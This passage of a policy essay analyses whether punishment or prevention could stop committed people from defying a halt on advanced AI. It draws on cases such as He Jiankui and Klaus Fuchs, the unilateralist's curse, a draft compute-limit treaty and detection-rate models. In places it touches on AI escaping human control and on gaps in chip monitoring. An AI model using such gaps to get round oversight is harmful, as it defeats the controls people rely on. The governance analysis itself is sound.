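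The comparison makes the suffragettes look more open than they were, since some of them secretly set fires and planted bombs between 1912 and 1914. Still, Rawls draws the same distinction between open and secret lawbreaking. His definition of civil disobedience includes a pensioner who waits beside her placard for the police but excludes a saboteur who wears a mask and runs, whatever the merits of the cause. The saboteur may hide only in order to strike again, though, and could be just as ready to go to prison in the end.

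The judges thought that prosecuting people afterwards was inadequate because members could conceal their plans, and that a ban would obstruct the group's recruitment and fund-raising. In this report's terms, they were relying on denial and prevention more than on frightening saboteurs. Arrests of people with placards cannot show whether the ban achieved either. A better test would compare attacks on property before and after the ban. According to Ammori's lawyer, the group had carried out 385 actions in five years, or about six a month, and officials had classed only three as terrorism.

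The threat may have worked best on people who never meant to break the law. The Court of Appeal accepted that the ban would have a "chilling effect" on a significant number of people who wanted to express lawful pro-Palestinian views but feared committing an offence or misunderstood what was legal. It considered this effect justified. The judges were predicting the effect without having measured it, but their prediction fits the logic of deterrence. It takes a much smaller risk to deter someone who mildly wants to attend a legal march than someone who has decided to be arrested.

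### Scientists who wanted a result

Protesters need an audience, but a scientist who breaks a rule usually needs time to finish the work, which makes scientists the closer comparison for AI developers in this respect. Four scientists broke, or proposed to break, a restraint on a powerful technology, and said they had good reasons.

| Scientist | What he did | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| He Jiankui | Edited human embryos, which led to births in 2018 | Three years in prison, from December 2019 |
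| Denis Rebrikov | Announced similar plans in 2019, with no known pregnancy | None |
| Klaus Fuchs | Gave the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union in 1945 | 14-year sentence in March 1950 |
| Theodore Hall | Gave the Soviet Union atomic secrets from 1944 | None |

### He Jiankui

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on embryos from couples in which the father had HIV. He wanted to disable CCR5, a gene the virus commonly uses to enter cells, so that the children would resist infection. Twin girls were born in 2018, and a third child was born from another pregnancy. In a video announcing the twins' births, he said that families needed the technology and added, "I'm willing to take the criticism for them".

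Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. The organisers of a 2015 international summit had also said it would be irresponsible to go ahead before the technique was safe and society broadly agreed to it. The medical case was weak, because clinics can already wash the sperm of a father with HIV to prevent him from infecting his child. The edits also did not reproduce the natural mutation known to protect people from HIV.

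In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. The court found that the team had forged an ethics approval and had pursued fame and profit. These findings don't rule out a sincere desire to help families, since a person can want both to help and to become famous.

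He Jiankui seems to have accepted criticism in advance but not prison. He had prepared videos, hired a publicist and planned to announce the births publicly, and he compared himself with Robert Edwards, whose work on in vitro fertilisation was condemned before it won a Nobel Prize. China had no specific criminal offence for what he did until it added one in 2021. He had some reason to expect honours if the birth was healthy and punishment only if he failed. His secrecy before the births is consistent with this, because it protected the project from interruption and ended when he thought he had succeeded.

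After leaving prison in 2022, he set up a laboratory in Beijing. He told a British newspaper in 2023 that he had moved too quickly, but in 2024 he told a Japanese one that he was proud of the work. He said he had resumed human embryo research, using discarded embryos, and would follow Chinese and international rules. On social media he has complained that ethics holds back science. There is no public evidence that he has started another pregnancy.

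His conduct has changed more than his opinions. Deterrence requires only a change in conduct, but prison may not have caused this one. Any new attempt would break a law written with his case in mind. Hospitals and officials also know who he is now, so it would be much harder for him to find patients and a clinic in secret, even if he did not fear another sentence.

### Denis Rebrikov

In June 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov told *Nature* that he was considering implanting embryos with an edited CCR5 gene. He planned to use them for women with HIV who responded poorly to drugs and were therefore more likely to infect a child. "I think I'm crazy enough to do it," he said. He later proposed to help deaf couples who shared a mutation in the GJB2 gene have a hearing child.

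He did not carry out either plan, as far as anyone knows. By October 2019 he was saying that he would not implant an edited embryo without the regulator's permission. The World Health Organization had urged regulators not to allow clinical use, and the Russian health ministry also considered it premature.

He Jiankui's prison sentence cannot explain that promise, because the court imposed the sentence two months later. When Rebrikov announced his plans, he already knew that He Jiankui had lost his university post and was under investigation. Knowing this might have made him more careful to seek approval, but it clearly did not persuade him to keep quiet.

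A better explanation is that Rebrikov had made his project depend on other people. He worked at a state medical centre in Moscow, wanted official permission and needed willing parents. A deaf couple who spoke to *Science* had not decided whether to go ahead. He also announced his intentions, which gave critics and officials months to respond. Rebrikov never showed that he would accept punishment for editing a child's genes, and he seems to have obeyed when he didn't get permission, so he is a poor example of a committed actor whom the state deterred.

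### Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall

The physicist Klaus Fuchs joined the German Communist Party in 1932 and fled to Britain after the Nazis took power. He began giving secrets to the Soviet Union in 1941, while working on Britain's atomic research, and continued after moving to the American bomb project. In 1945 he handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He acted from political conviction and believed that the Western Allies were letting Germany and the Soviet Union fight each other to death.

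By the time Fuchs was punished, the Soviet Union had already used the information he gave it in 1945. It tested a close copy of the American bomb in August 1949, and historians commonly estimate that espionage saved it a year or two. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, after American codebreakers had found evidence against him in Soviet cables, and a London court gave him 14 years, the maximum for the offence. He served about nine, then moved to East Germany and resumed his scientific career.

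Fuchs's expectations are less clear. Biographers report that when his lawyer asked whether he knew the maximum penalty, he replied that it was death, which suggests that by then he was ready to face execution. But he had hidden his spying for eight years, and when he confessed he seems to have hoped to keep his job at Britain's atomic research centre. He probably accepted a serious risk from the beginning and preferred not to dwell on it. His conduct does not suggest that he wanted punishment or thought it would help his cause.

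Theodore Hall was 19 and working at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, when he approached Soviet agents in 1944. He later said he had feared what the United States might do if it alone had atomic weapons. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but he admitted nothing. The main evidence against him was in decoded Soviet cables, which the government would not reveal in court, and it never charged him. He spent much of his later career as a biophysicist in Cambridge.

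Hall may have been willing to die for the result despite his secrecy, because even someone ready to die has good reason to hide. If execution is certain, the actor in the earlier examples, who values success at 1,000 years of life, needs at least a 5% chance of success to justify acting. If hiding reduces the chance of execution to one in ten, the actor needs only a 0.5% chance.

Hall never renounced what he had done. In a statement published in 1997, he admitted he had been wrong about the nature of the Soviet state, but still thought the "brash youth" he had been "had the right end of the stick". In 1953, as the United States prepared to execute Julius and Ethel Rosenberg for conspiring to pass atomic secrets, he considered confessing to try to save them. According to his wife, Joan, he felt he was more responsible than they were, and she persuaded him to stay silent.

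## Would someone who defied a halt on advanced AI be like these people?

No government has imposed a general halt on advanced AI, so nobody has yet defied one. The Sanders and Casar bill is not law. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes a worldwide halt on the most advanced systems, which might last decades, until researchers have good reason to think resuming would not be catastrophic. Any prediction about people who would defy a halt therefore has to rest on a comparison with martyrs, protesters and scientists who broke other rules.

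### Reasons for defying a halt

Several existing views could lead someone to defy a halt in good conscience. The best-known supporters of these views argue for them in public, and holding one is not evidence that a person would break the law.

One such view comes from the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in a 2023 manifesto that slowing AI down "will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023). For someone who agrees, defying a halt matters more the longer it would otherwise last. A two-year halt delays a cure by two years at most, but a thirty-year halt could delay it beyond the lifetime of most people who are now ill. Fortune questioned whether anyone seriously wanted to slow down AI in science and medicine. A government could weaken this motive by exempting medical systems or setting an end date.

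Other people would welcome AI as humanity's successor. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, is the best-known example. In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, Sutton describes AI as "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and says people should embrace it. He expects power to flow naturally to the most intelligent agents, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his argument that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. Many supporters of a halt fear that humans will lose control of AI. Warning of this would have less effect on a developer who thought AI systems ought to take over eventually.

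A developer might also believe that someone careful has to build the technology before someone careless does. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes two versions of this argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that superintelligence would give its owners "complete dominance". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Both were writing in 2024 about what governments should do, and Anthropic has since suggested a global pause.

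This motive depends on what the rival is doing. Katzke and Futerman imagine a government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system if it goes ahead, and a 20% chance that a rival will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. If inspections convinced it that the chance of the rival building one was only 5%, the same reasoning would lead it to stop.

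The physicist Joseph Rotblat went through something similar, as *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, because he had come to think he had overestimated the German threat.

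Finally, someone might believe that no authority may forbid research. Sutton's abstract takes a milder position, opposing "centralized control based on fear/safety". The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, came closer to the stronger view in the late 1970s, when they worked out how the hydrogen bomb functions and decided to publish it. Bostrom and colleagues report that the staff thought secrecy let a small elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny. In 1979 a federal judge ordered the magazine not to print the article. The editors rejected the restriction on principle but obeyed it while they appealed. A newspaper then printed a letter with similar information, the government dropped the case, and the article appeared.

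### The unilateralist's curse

The judge's order failed because one other publisher was willing to act. Bostrom and colleagues call the general problem the "unilateralist's curse". When any one of several people can do something that affects everybody, it will happen too often, even if they all mean well, because only one of them has to overestimate the benefit.

The name "unilateralist's curse" comes from the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everybody else thought the item was worth less (Armstrong 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

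Suppose that finishing a forbidden AI system would do more harm than good, with a value of −1 on a scale where anything above zero is worth doing. Several developers estimate its value. Their estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, and about two-thirds fall between −2 and 0 (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1). Each developer therefore has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the project worthwhile.

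| Developers who could act alone | Chance that at least one goes ahead | Highest estimate, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | −1.0 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 82% | +0.5 |
| 20 | 97% | +0.9 |

Bostrom and colleagues use the case of four developers, and the other rows follow from the same formula. If there are ten developers, their average estimate will probably be close to the truth, but the project goes ahead regardless of the average because the most optimistic developer is sincerely mistaken.

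Punishment can help by making developers require a higher estimate before they act. If every developer held back unless their estimate was above +1, the chance that at least one of ten went ahead would fall from 82% to 21%. But those who still acted would be the ones who had overestimated the most. The same punishment also raises the required estimate least for the most committed developers.

The example assumes that the project is harmful, so it can't show that a halt is justified. If the project's true value were +1, it would be good that somebody was almost certain to act. The example also assumes that people make errors independently. AI developers often train in the same places and read the same papers, so ten developers may provide only three or four independent judgements. That would make a lone defector less likely, but would also increase the chance that all of them were wrong.

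A defector could also use the same argument against the halt. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse applies equally when any one party can block something, as when every signatory has to ratify a treaty. If ending a halt required every government's consent, the government that most exaggerated the danger would decide how long the halt lasted.

### Remedies that rely on self-doubt

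Bostrom and colleagues suggest three ways to make people who could act alone less willing to do so, none of which involves frightening anyone.

The simplest approach is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This sometimes settles the disagreement, but people can still disagree after seeing the same facts, and the facts may be too dangerous to share.

People can also correct for their own likely error. A sensible bidder at an auction bids less than the item seems to be worth, because the winner is usually someone who overestimated it. Similarly, a developer can ask what a project is probably worth if everyone else who could have built it decided not to. Bostrom and colleagues work this out for projects that are as likely to be good as bad, when people's errors are as large as the real differences between projects. With two people, each should act only if their estimate is above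 0.54. With four, the threshold rises to 1. This method requires no communication, but few people could do the calculation for a real decision.

The remaining approach is to let the group decide, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". A developer can obey the halt while still believing it is a terrible mistake. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because tall people are no more likely than others to be too optimistic. More practical rules are to follow existing laws, to hold a majority vote, or to act only if one thinks a majority would approve.

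Scientists have paused their own research before. In mid-1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the following February, when attendees at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines for continuing. But the scientists waited less than a year, and a halt on AI might last for decades.

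Unlike punishment, self-doubt works on people whom nobody is watching, and it can grow with commitment, because someone who cares more about the outcome has more reason to worry about being wrong. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people who account for their own fallibility largely escape the unilateralist's curse.

But value-confident defectors don't doubt themselves enough. They think their own errors are small, and they can attribute everyone else's disagreement to ignorance or fear. They already know from the halt that many people disagree with them, so if they gave disagreement much weight, they would probably have stopped.

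Their reasons also matter, because the model assumes that everybody is trying to estimate the same thing. Someone who wants to save lives or beat a careless rival is relying on predictions that evidence can show to be wrong. But two people who disagree about whether AI successors would be a good outcome may agree about everything that will happen, and then neither has made an error that evidence could correct. Someone whose disagreement is about values could still "comply in action", but someone who denies that any authority may forbid research rejects that too.

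Voting raises the question of who should vote. People who thought advanced AI was a bad idea may never have learned to build it, so a vote among those who could build it would be skewed towards going ahead. Bostrom and colleagues also imagine five nations that could each carry out a project to cool the planet. Four agree to accept the result of a vote, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. They suggest the other four might exclude it, partly to encourage nations to accept such votes, but exclusion is a very small penalty for a nation that planned to ignore the result.

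Defectors have a better argument from history. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress seems to have come from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American involvement in Vietnam, although most of his colleagues would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats this record as a reason to reject their principle.

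Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that past societies may have been so hostile to dissent that some overconfidence was useful. A confident developer will easily identify with Ellsberg. But the unilateralist's curse is worse when an action is irreversible, and nobody may be able to switch off a superintelligent system that has escaped human control.

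### Would governments need much enforcement?

Katzke and Futerman argue that an international agreement not to build superintelligence would need little enforcement. They start from the assumption that makes people want to race, that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. If that is true, rivals have a reason to attack the project before it is finished. Developers in a hurry are also more likely to lose control of the system. Even if they kept control, a handful of people would have enough power to end democracy in their own country. A state that cares most about its survival should therefore prefer that nobody builds it.

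They call this situation a trust dilemma, and illustrate it with these payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

A state that trusts its rival to hold back will hold back too, because it then gets 10 rather than 2. It races only if it expects its rival to race, because it then gets 1 rather than 0. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice whenever the state sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. Inspections could therefore be good enough even if they were far from perfect. Katzke and Futerman think a shared fear of war "may be enforcement enough", and reject the idea that such a treaty must depend on a readiness to bomb illegal data centres.

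The argument depends on states being rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman assume this without defending it, because they aim to show that people who favour a race contradict themselves.

A value-confident defector can be perfectly rational and know all the relevant facts, but does not put survival first. Suppose a developer who thinks that delay kills millions values building the system alone at 20 instead of 2. Going ahead is now better than holding back, whether the others hold back (20 against 10) or race (1 against 0). More trust doesn't help, because if inspectors proved that everyone else was obeying the halt, this developer would be more confident of finishing first.

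A developer who only wants to beat a careless rival is different. That person fits the trust dilemma well, since they would prefer that nobody built the system and mainly fear that somebody else will. Good inspections could remove their reason to defect.

The people who run a state can also have different interests from the state itself. Katzke and Futerman warn that those in charge of a superintelligent system would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their country. A president or a company director might therefore gain from a project that endangered the state. In a footnote, they accept that strong verification may still be worthwhile because of non-state actors.

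### Martyrs, protesters, scientists and AI developers

| | Martyr | Protester | Scientist | Value-confident defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is valued | A cause, and sometimes death for it | A change in law or policy | A result | A working AI system and its effects |
| Openness to argument | Mainly to people they respect | Varies, though they appeal to public opinion | Varies: Rotblat changed his mind, Hall did not | Depends on the motive |
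| Need for helpers | Usually an organisation | Other protesters and an audience | Few for a spy, more for a clinic | Probably many |
| What failure costs the cause | Little, if the death inspires others | Little, since an arrest can win support | Sometimes stricter rules | Possibly a longer halt, or a disaster |
| Does success end the power to punish? | Yes, by the attacker's death | Not by itself | Not usually | Possibly |

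The defector most resembles the scientist, since both want a result and have good reason to work in secret. A failure can also harm their cause much more than an arrest harms a protest movement. After He Jiankui's experiment, China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime, and an illegal AI project could likewise make a halt stricter or longer. If the scandal after a failure would delay new medicines by half as long as success would bring them forward, the project is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above one in three, even without punishment.

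The risk that defiance would lengthen the halt should restrain people who think more people will die because of delay, and give them reason to restrain each other. It would not restrain a developer who was convinced that a careless rival was about to finish, because that developer would expect the rival to win even if the halt were extended.

A project could also fail by producing a system that nobody can control, which might kill the people the developer meant to save. In principle this is the strongest deterrent, and no government has to impose it, but each developer responds only to their own estimate of the danger. The reasoning behind the unilateralist's curse implies that whoever goes ahead will probably be among those who underestimate the danger most.

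Katzke and Futerman expect that only well-resourced states could attempt the first superintelligence project, though they note that better algorithms could change this. As long as it remains true, a defector cannot work alone, as Roske and English did, and would have to rely on colleagues and suppliers who might be much less committed.

The largest difference is that success could protect someone who defied a halt from punishment. Klaus Fuchs succeeded and still went to prison, but someone who controlled a superintelligent system might be beyond the reach of any court. A less powerful system could also protect its maker. If it cured cancer, for example, it would be hard to find a jury willing to convict the person who built it.

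That prospect would also tempt people who just want money or power. They might talk like idealists and believe what they say, and a government could not easily tell them apart from committed actors. But it could deter them more easily by making failure likely, because they need much better odds of success than committed actors do.

### An attack on an AI developer

Conviction can also turn people against AI developers. On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to the top of a gate but hurt nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters later that morning.

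An FBI agent's affidavit, Villalobos (2026), *Criminal Complaint*, alleges that he threw the firebomb at about 3:37 a.m. and fled, then struck the glass doors of the headquarters with a chair at about 5 a.m. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police allegedly found kerosene on him, along with a document that carried his name, warned of human extinction, and listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to be AI executives, board members and investors. It also said that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example" and show that he was sincere.

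If he wrote that, he was taking a risk to show that he was sincere, much as Rawls thought protesters do, though Rawls would have rejected his purpose. He allegedly also emailed a version to people at his former college the same day, which would have made it almost certain that the police would identify him. A longer sentence seems unlikely to deter someone who confesses in advance under his own name.

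One of his lawyers instead attributed his actions to a mental health crisis and said he had publicly supported "peaceful measures" against the dangers of AI (Newsday, 2026). He had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February, according to Courthouse News. If he was psychotic at the time, as the defence says, the case reveals little about how committed people respond to threats of punishment.

California prosecutors charged him with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He also faces federal charges of attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years, and possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces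 Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026).

He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May (Associated Press, 2026). In June, police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, because they suspected she might have helped him (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). In July, when no court had yet tried him on any of the charges, a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*).

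## How much of the work would prevention have to do?

When a government cannot deter a defector, it has to stop the project. The most detailed plan for doing this worldwide comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles for the United States and China to lead and other countries to join. No government has adopted it.

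### What the draft treaty would require

The treaty would ban any AI training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. That many chips could perform 10²² operations in a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. A small hidden cluster could therefore carry out a forbidden run, but only slowly.

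Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use would show what the monitored chips were doing. If the inspectors could not tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Officials would also track new chips from the factory onwards, which is practical because very few companies can make them.

Better algorithms would let developers build more capable systems with the same hardware, so the treaty would also ban or closely supervise research that makes general-purpose AI more powerful or much cheaper to train. It would still allow specialised work such as medical diagnosis. Each country would set penalties high enough to be "a sufficient deterrent". The draft specifies no prison terms, but a footnote suggests that governments might treat deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. In a post about countries outside the treaty, MIRI adds that researchers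 should know they risk arrest even if they move to one of those countries.

American and Chinese officials could find offenders by interviewing people who used to do the restricted research, tracking where they work and placing auditors in organisations that might resume it. Whistleblowers would receive legal protection and asylum. If a state tried to build superintelligence, other countries would first impose sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres.

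### Which parts threaten and which prevent

| Provision | Main effect on a committed defector |
|---|---|
| Penalties for forbidden research | Punishment |
| Sanctions and visa bans | Punishment, mostly of the state that shelters the project |
| Keeping chips in monitored facilities | Prevention, and denial if the defector knows about it |
| Switching off, seizing or destroying chips | Prevention |
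| Interviews, auditors and whistleblowers | Detection, which makes both punishment and prevention more likely |
| Paid work for former AI developers | Little direct effect, but fewer people willing to help |

The treaty controls chips mainly by prevention and research mainly by threats. A chip without power cannot train anything, whatever its owner believes. Research is harder to interrupt because, as Scher and colleagues concede, a project to develop a different kind of AI might involve only a few researchers and ordinary computers. If those researchers accepted the risk of prison, little would stop them unless someone reported them.

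Scher and colleagues argue that military action has to remain available so that deterrence holds even against people who think superintelligence would be good for the world. But if someone believed that a project would save millions of lives, a threat to bomb its data centre would deter them only if it made the project likely to fail. Even if the threat didn't deter them, the bombing itself would stop the project, provided that the attackers found the right building in time.

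Controls built into the chips could make some forbidden projects impossible without inspections or bombing. *Part III* of a study of such controls (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) compares two kinds of agreement. In the first, the controls let a country prove what its chips are doing, and countries comply because the others would retaliate if they stopped. In the second, the chips cannot run forbidden calculations, and changing the rules requires cryptographic signatures from many of the participating countries.

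Aarne and Petrie think the first kind would probably be more stable between states, because a country that caught its rival cheating could drop its own restrictions at once, leaving the cheat with only a small lead. The second kind has an obvious advantage against a value-confident defector inside one of those countries, because it works on people who don't care about retaliation. But someone who discovered a flaw in the controls might unlock a very large number of chips while everyone else's stayed restricted.

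### Before training, after training and after release

A defector is easiest to stop before training begins. According to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running the finished model takes only a few. Scher and colleagues think governments could find a data centre with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and expect that fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Before training, the police are looking for a warehouse-sized site that uses an enormous amount of electricity, but afterwards the chips they need to find may fit in a cupboard.

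The finished model is also easy to copy. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and normal training leaves many copies on different machines. Barnett says nobody has solved the problem of proving to another government that no copies were kept. If a defector published the model and thousands of people downloaded it, the release would be almost impossible to reverse, according to Barnett.

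A defector who accepts prison needs only to stay free until the upload of a dangerous model finishes. An arrest an hour later would punish the defector but not undo the release, just as arresting Klaus Fuchs did not recover the secrets he had passed on. A government would have to complete nearly all its preventive work before the model existed.

Existing models are a gap in this defence. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. Many were free to download, and the treaty would not stop people from using them. It would ban anyone from training them further with more than 10²³ operations, but 16 H100s could perform that many in about ten weeks. Someone with a small, legal cluster could therefore break this rule without using a monitored facility, although the limited memory of so few chips would make the largest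 models harder to retrain.

How much this matters depends on what people could turn an existing model into. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that the models of the time did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Every stronger model released before a halt makes that judgement less reliable. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if people could modify it to help build another that directly causes catastrophic harm.

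Better algorithms would gradually weaken the control of chips as well. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. Suppose a dangerous system would take 10²⁶ operations to train today. The requirement would fall below the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ in just over four years at the slower rate, or just over one year at the faster rate. If the ban on research slowed the decline to 10% a year, the limit would hold for about 44 years.

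Chip monitoring, the treaty's strongest part, can work for decades only if researchers mostly stop finding ways to do without the chips. The treaty's weakest part is its effort to stop that research, which relies heavily on threats. A committed researcher who found and published a method that needs far fewer chips would make every later defector harder to stop, even if the researcher never trained a dangerous system.

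### The monitoring that deters and the monitoring that stops

The amount of monitoring needed depends on whether it has to deter people or catch them. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how much is needed to keep two rival countries to a pause. If one country secretly resumes work, it gains a decisive advantage unless the other finds out in time to restart its own programme and race. At the start of the pause, "in time" means within 12 months, the time the trailing country would need to catch up with the leader.

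Gan gives each country illustrative values of 2.5 for a pause that holds, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1.0 for a race. If cheating has a 68% chance of going undiscovered, its expected value is 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, the same as honouring the agreement. A 32% chance of discovery is therefore enough to deter a country with these values.

In the model, monitoring produces findings at random. If it would detect a secret project *m* times a month on average, the chance that it finds nothing during a window of *w* months is e^(−*mw*). To keep the cheat's chance of success down to a level β, the monitoring has to reach

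***m* = ln(1/β) / *w***

| Findings per month | Chance that a secret project succeeds within 12 months | What this rate achieves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.032 | 68% | Just enough to deter Gan's rival |
| 0.056 | 51% | The most that either country would pay for |
| 0.25 | 5% | Catches 19 projects in 20 in time |

At the lowest rate, an average of 31 months would pass before a finding. A calculating rival would still comply, because cheating offers a small gain and a larger loss. But anyone who did cheat would probably succeed. Holding the chance of success to 5% would take nearly eight times as much monitoring, which is about four and a half times as much as either country would agree to pay for in Gan's example.

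The requirement also rises over time. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months, so a secret project that starts later can catch up sooner. After two years the window has shrunk from 12 months to 5.74. Deterring the rival then takes 0.067 findings a month, already more than either country would pay for, and holding success to 5% takes 0.52. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose could slow this, because it would let the United States and China cap chip production.

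Gan models states, so applying the formula to committed individuals is an extension. The engineer in the earlier examples has a success threshold of 4.8% if a life sentence follows only a failure. If discovery is the only way to fail, deterring the engineer requires ln(1/0.048)/12, or about 0.25, findings a month. Stopping 19 projects in 20 requires practically the same amount of monitoring.

The state, then, cannot save money by relying on fear to stop someone this committed. It has to build a system that would catch almost everyone. Deterrence is a by-product of that system, and it depends on the engineer knowing how good the system is. Overconfident people may put their chance of escaping detection at 30% when it is really 5%, and the police would then have to stop them.

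In Gan's model, detection allows the rival to restart but does not stop the secret project, and the threat to restart is not always believable. When Gan uses the much higher risks of the scenario behind the model, in which an immediate race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, a country that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than race. No amount of monitoring then deters cheating until about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable.

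Retaliation of this kind would be even less useful against some value-confident defectors. A developer who thinks the halt is costing millions of lives might be delighted if being discovered led another country to start building too. Detection would instead have to lead the police to stop the developer in time. If the police took two months to act, only ten months of the window would be left for detection, and the monthly detection rate needed to hold the chance of success to 5% would rise from 0.25 to 0.30.

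### Fewer attempts or better defences

People might make many attempts to break a halt that lasted for decades, and a single success could end it. Suppose people make ten attempts over 50 years and a government wants a 95% chance that all of them fail. If each attempt has the same independent chance of failing, that chance must be about 99.5%, because 0.995 to the tenth power is roughly 0.95.

| Attempts in 50 years | Reliability needed for a 95% chance that none succeeds | Chance that none succeeds if the reliability is 95% |
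|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 86% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 60% |
| 30 | 99.8% | 21% |

The numbers of attempts are invented, but they illustrate how deterrence could help even if the most committed people ignored it. If threats kept out enough undecided people and helpers that only one project went ahead, the government could accept a one-in-20 chance of missing it, instead of one in 200.

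By Gan's formula, the better defence would not be prohibitively expensive. Reducing the chance of success within 12 months from 5% to 0.5% would require less than double the rate of findings, from 0.25 to 0.44 a month. But the formula assumes that monitoring would eventually find any project. Real monitoring has blind spots, such as a military site that inspectors cannot enter, and more frequent inspections elsewhere would not reveal a project hidden there. A defect in the chip controls could also let several attempts through, so their chances of success would not be independent.

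Deterrence also tends to remove the attempts that are least likely to succeed. If nine of the ten projects are amateurish and each has a 99.9% chance of failing, while the tenth is expert and has a 90% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is 89%. Deterring all nine amateurs raises that chance only to 90%. The gain is much larger if the threat of punishment also scares off a supplier or colleague whom the expert project cannot replace.

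Stricter enforcement could also provoke more attempts, as some measures against terrorism may have done. If prevention stops each of ten attempts with 99% reliability, there is a 90% chance that none succeeds. If harsher surveillance raised the reliability to 99.5% but made enough enemies to double the number of attempts, the chance that none succeeds would still be 90%.

### Searching people who have done nothing

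Nearly everyone such a system watched would be innocent. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that some 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. If officials checked all 70,000 every year and wrongly flagged 1%, they would raise 700 false alarms a year, or 35,000 over 50 years. If the ten real projects had five members each and the checks caught all 50 people, only about one alarm in 700 would be justified.

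A person might face an awkward interview or lose their job and passport because of a false alarm. A country might suffer an air strike on a data centre where no one was doing anything wrong. Gan's model leaves out these harms because it assumes that every finding is true. In practice, officials who lowered the standard of evidence to catch more defectors would also accuse more innocent people.

Watching hardware is much less intrusive than watching people. A power meter on a data centre reveals little about anyone's politics or friendships, and most owners of 10,000 chips are companies and governments. This advantage would disappear if algorithms improved until ordinary computers were enough. Officials might then want to watch everyone with a basic technical knowledge of AI, whom Scher and colleagues estimate to number between a few million and tens of millions. Checking ten million people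 with the same 1% error rate would produce 100,000 false alarms a year.

### The vulnerable world

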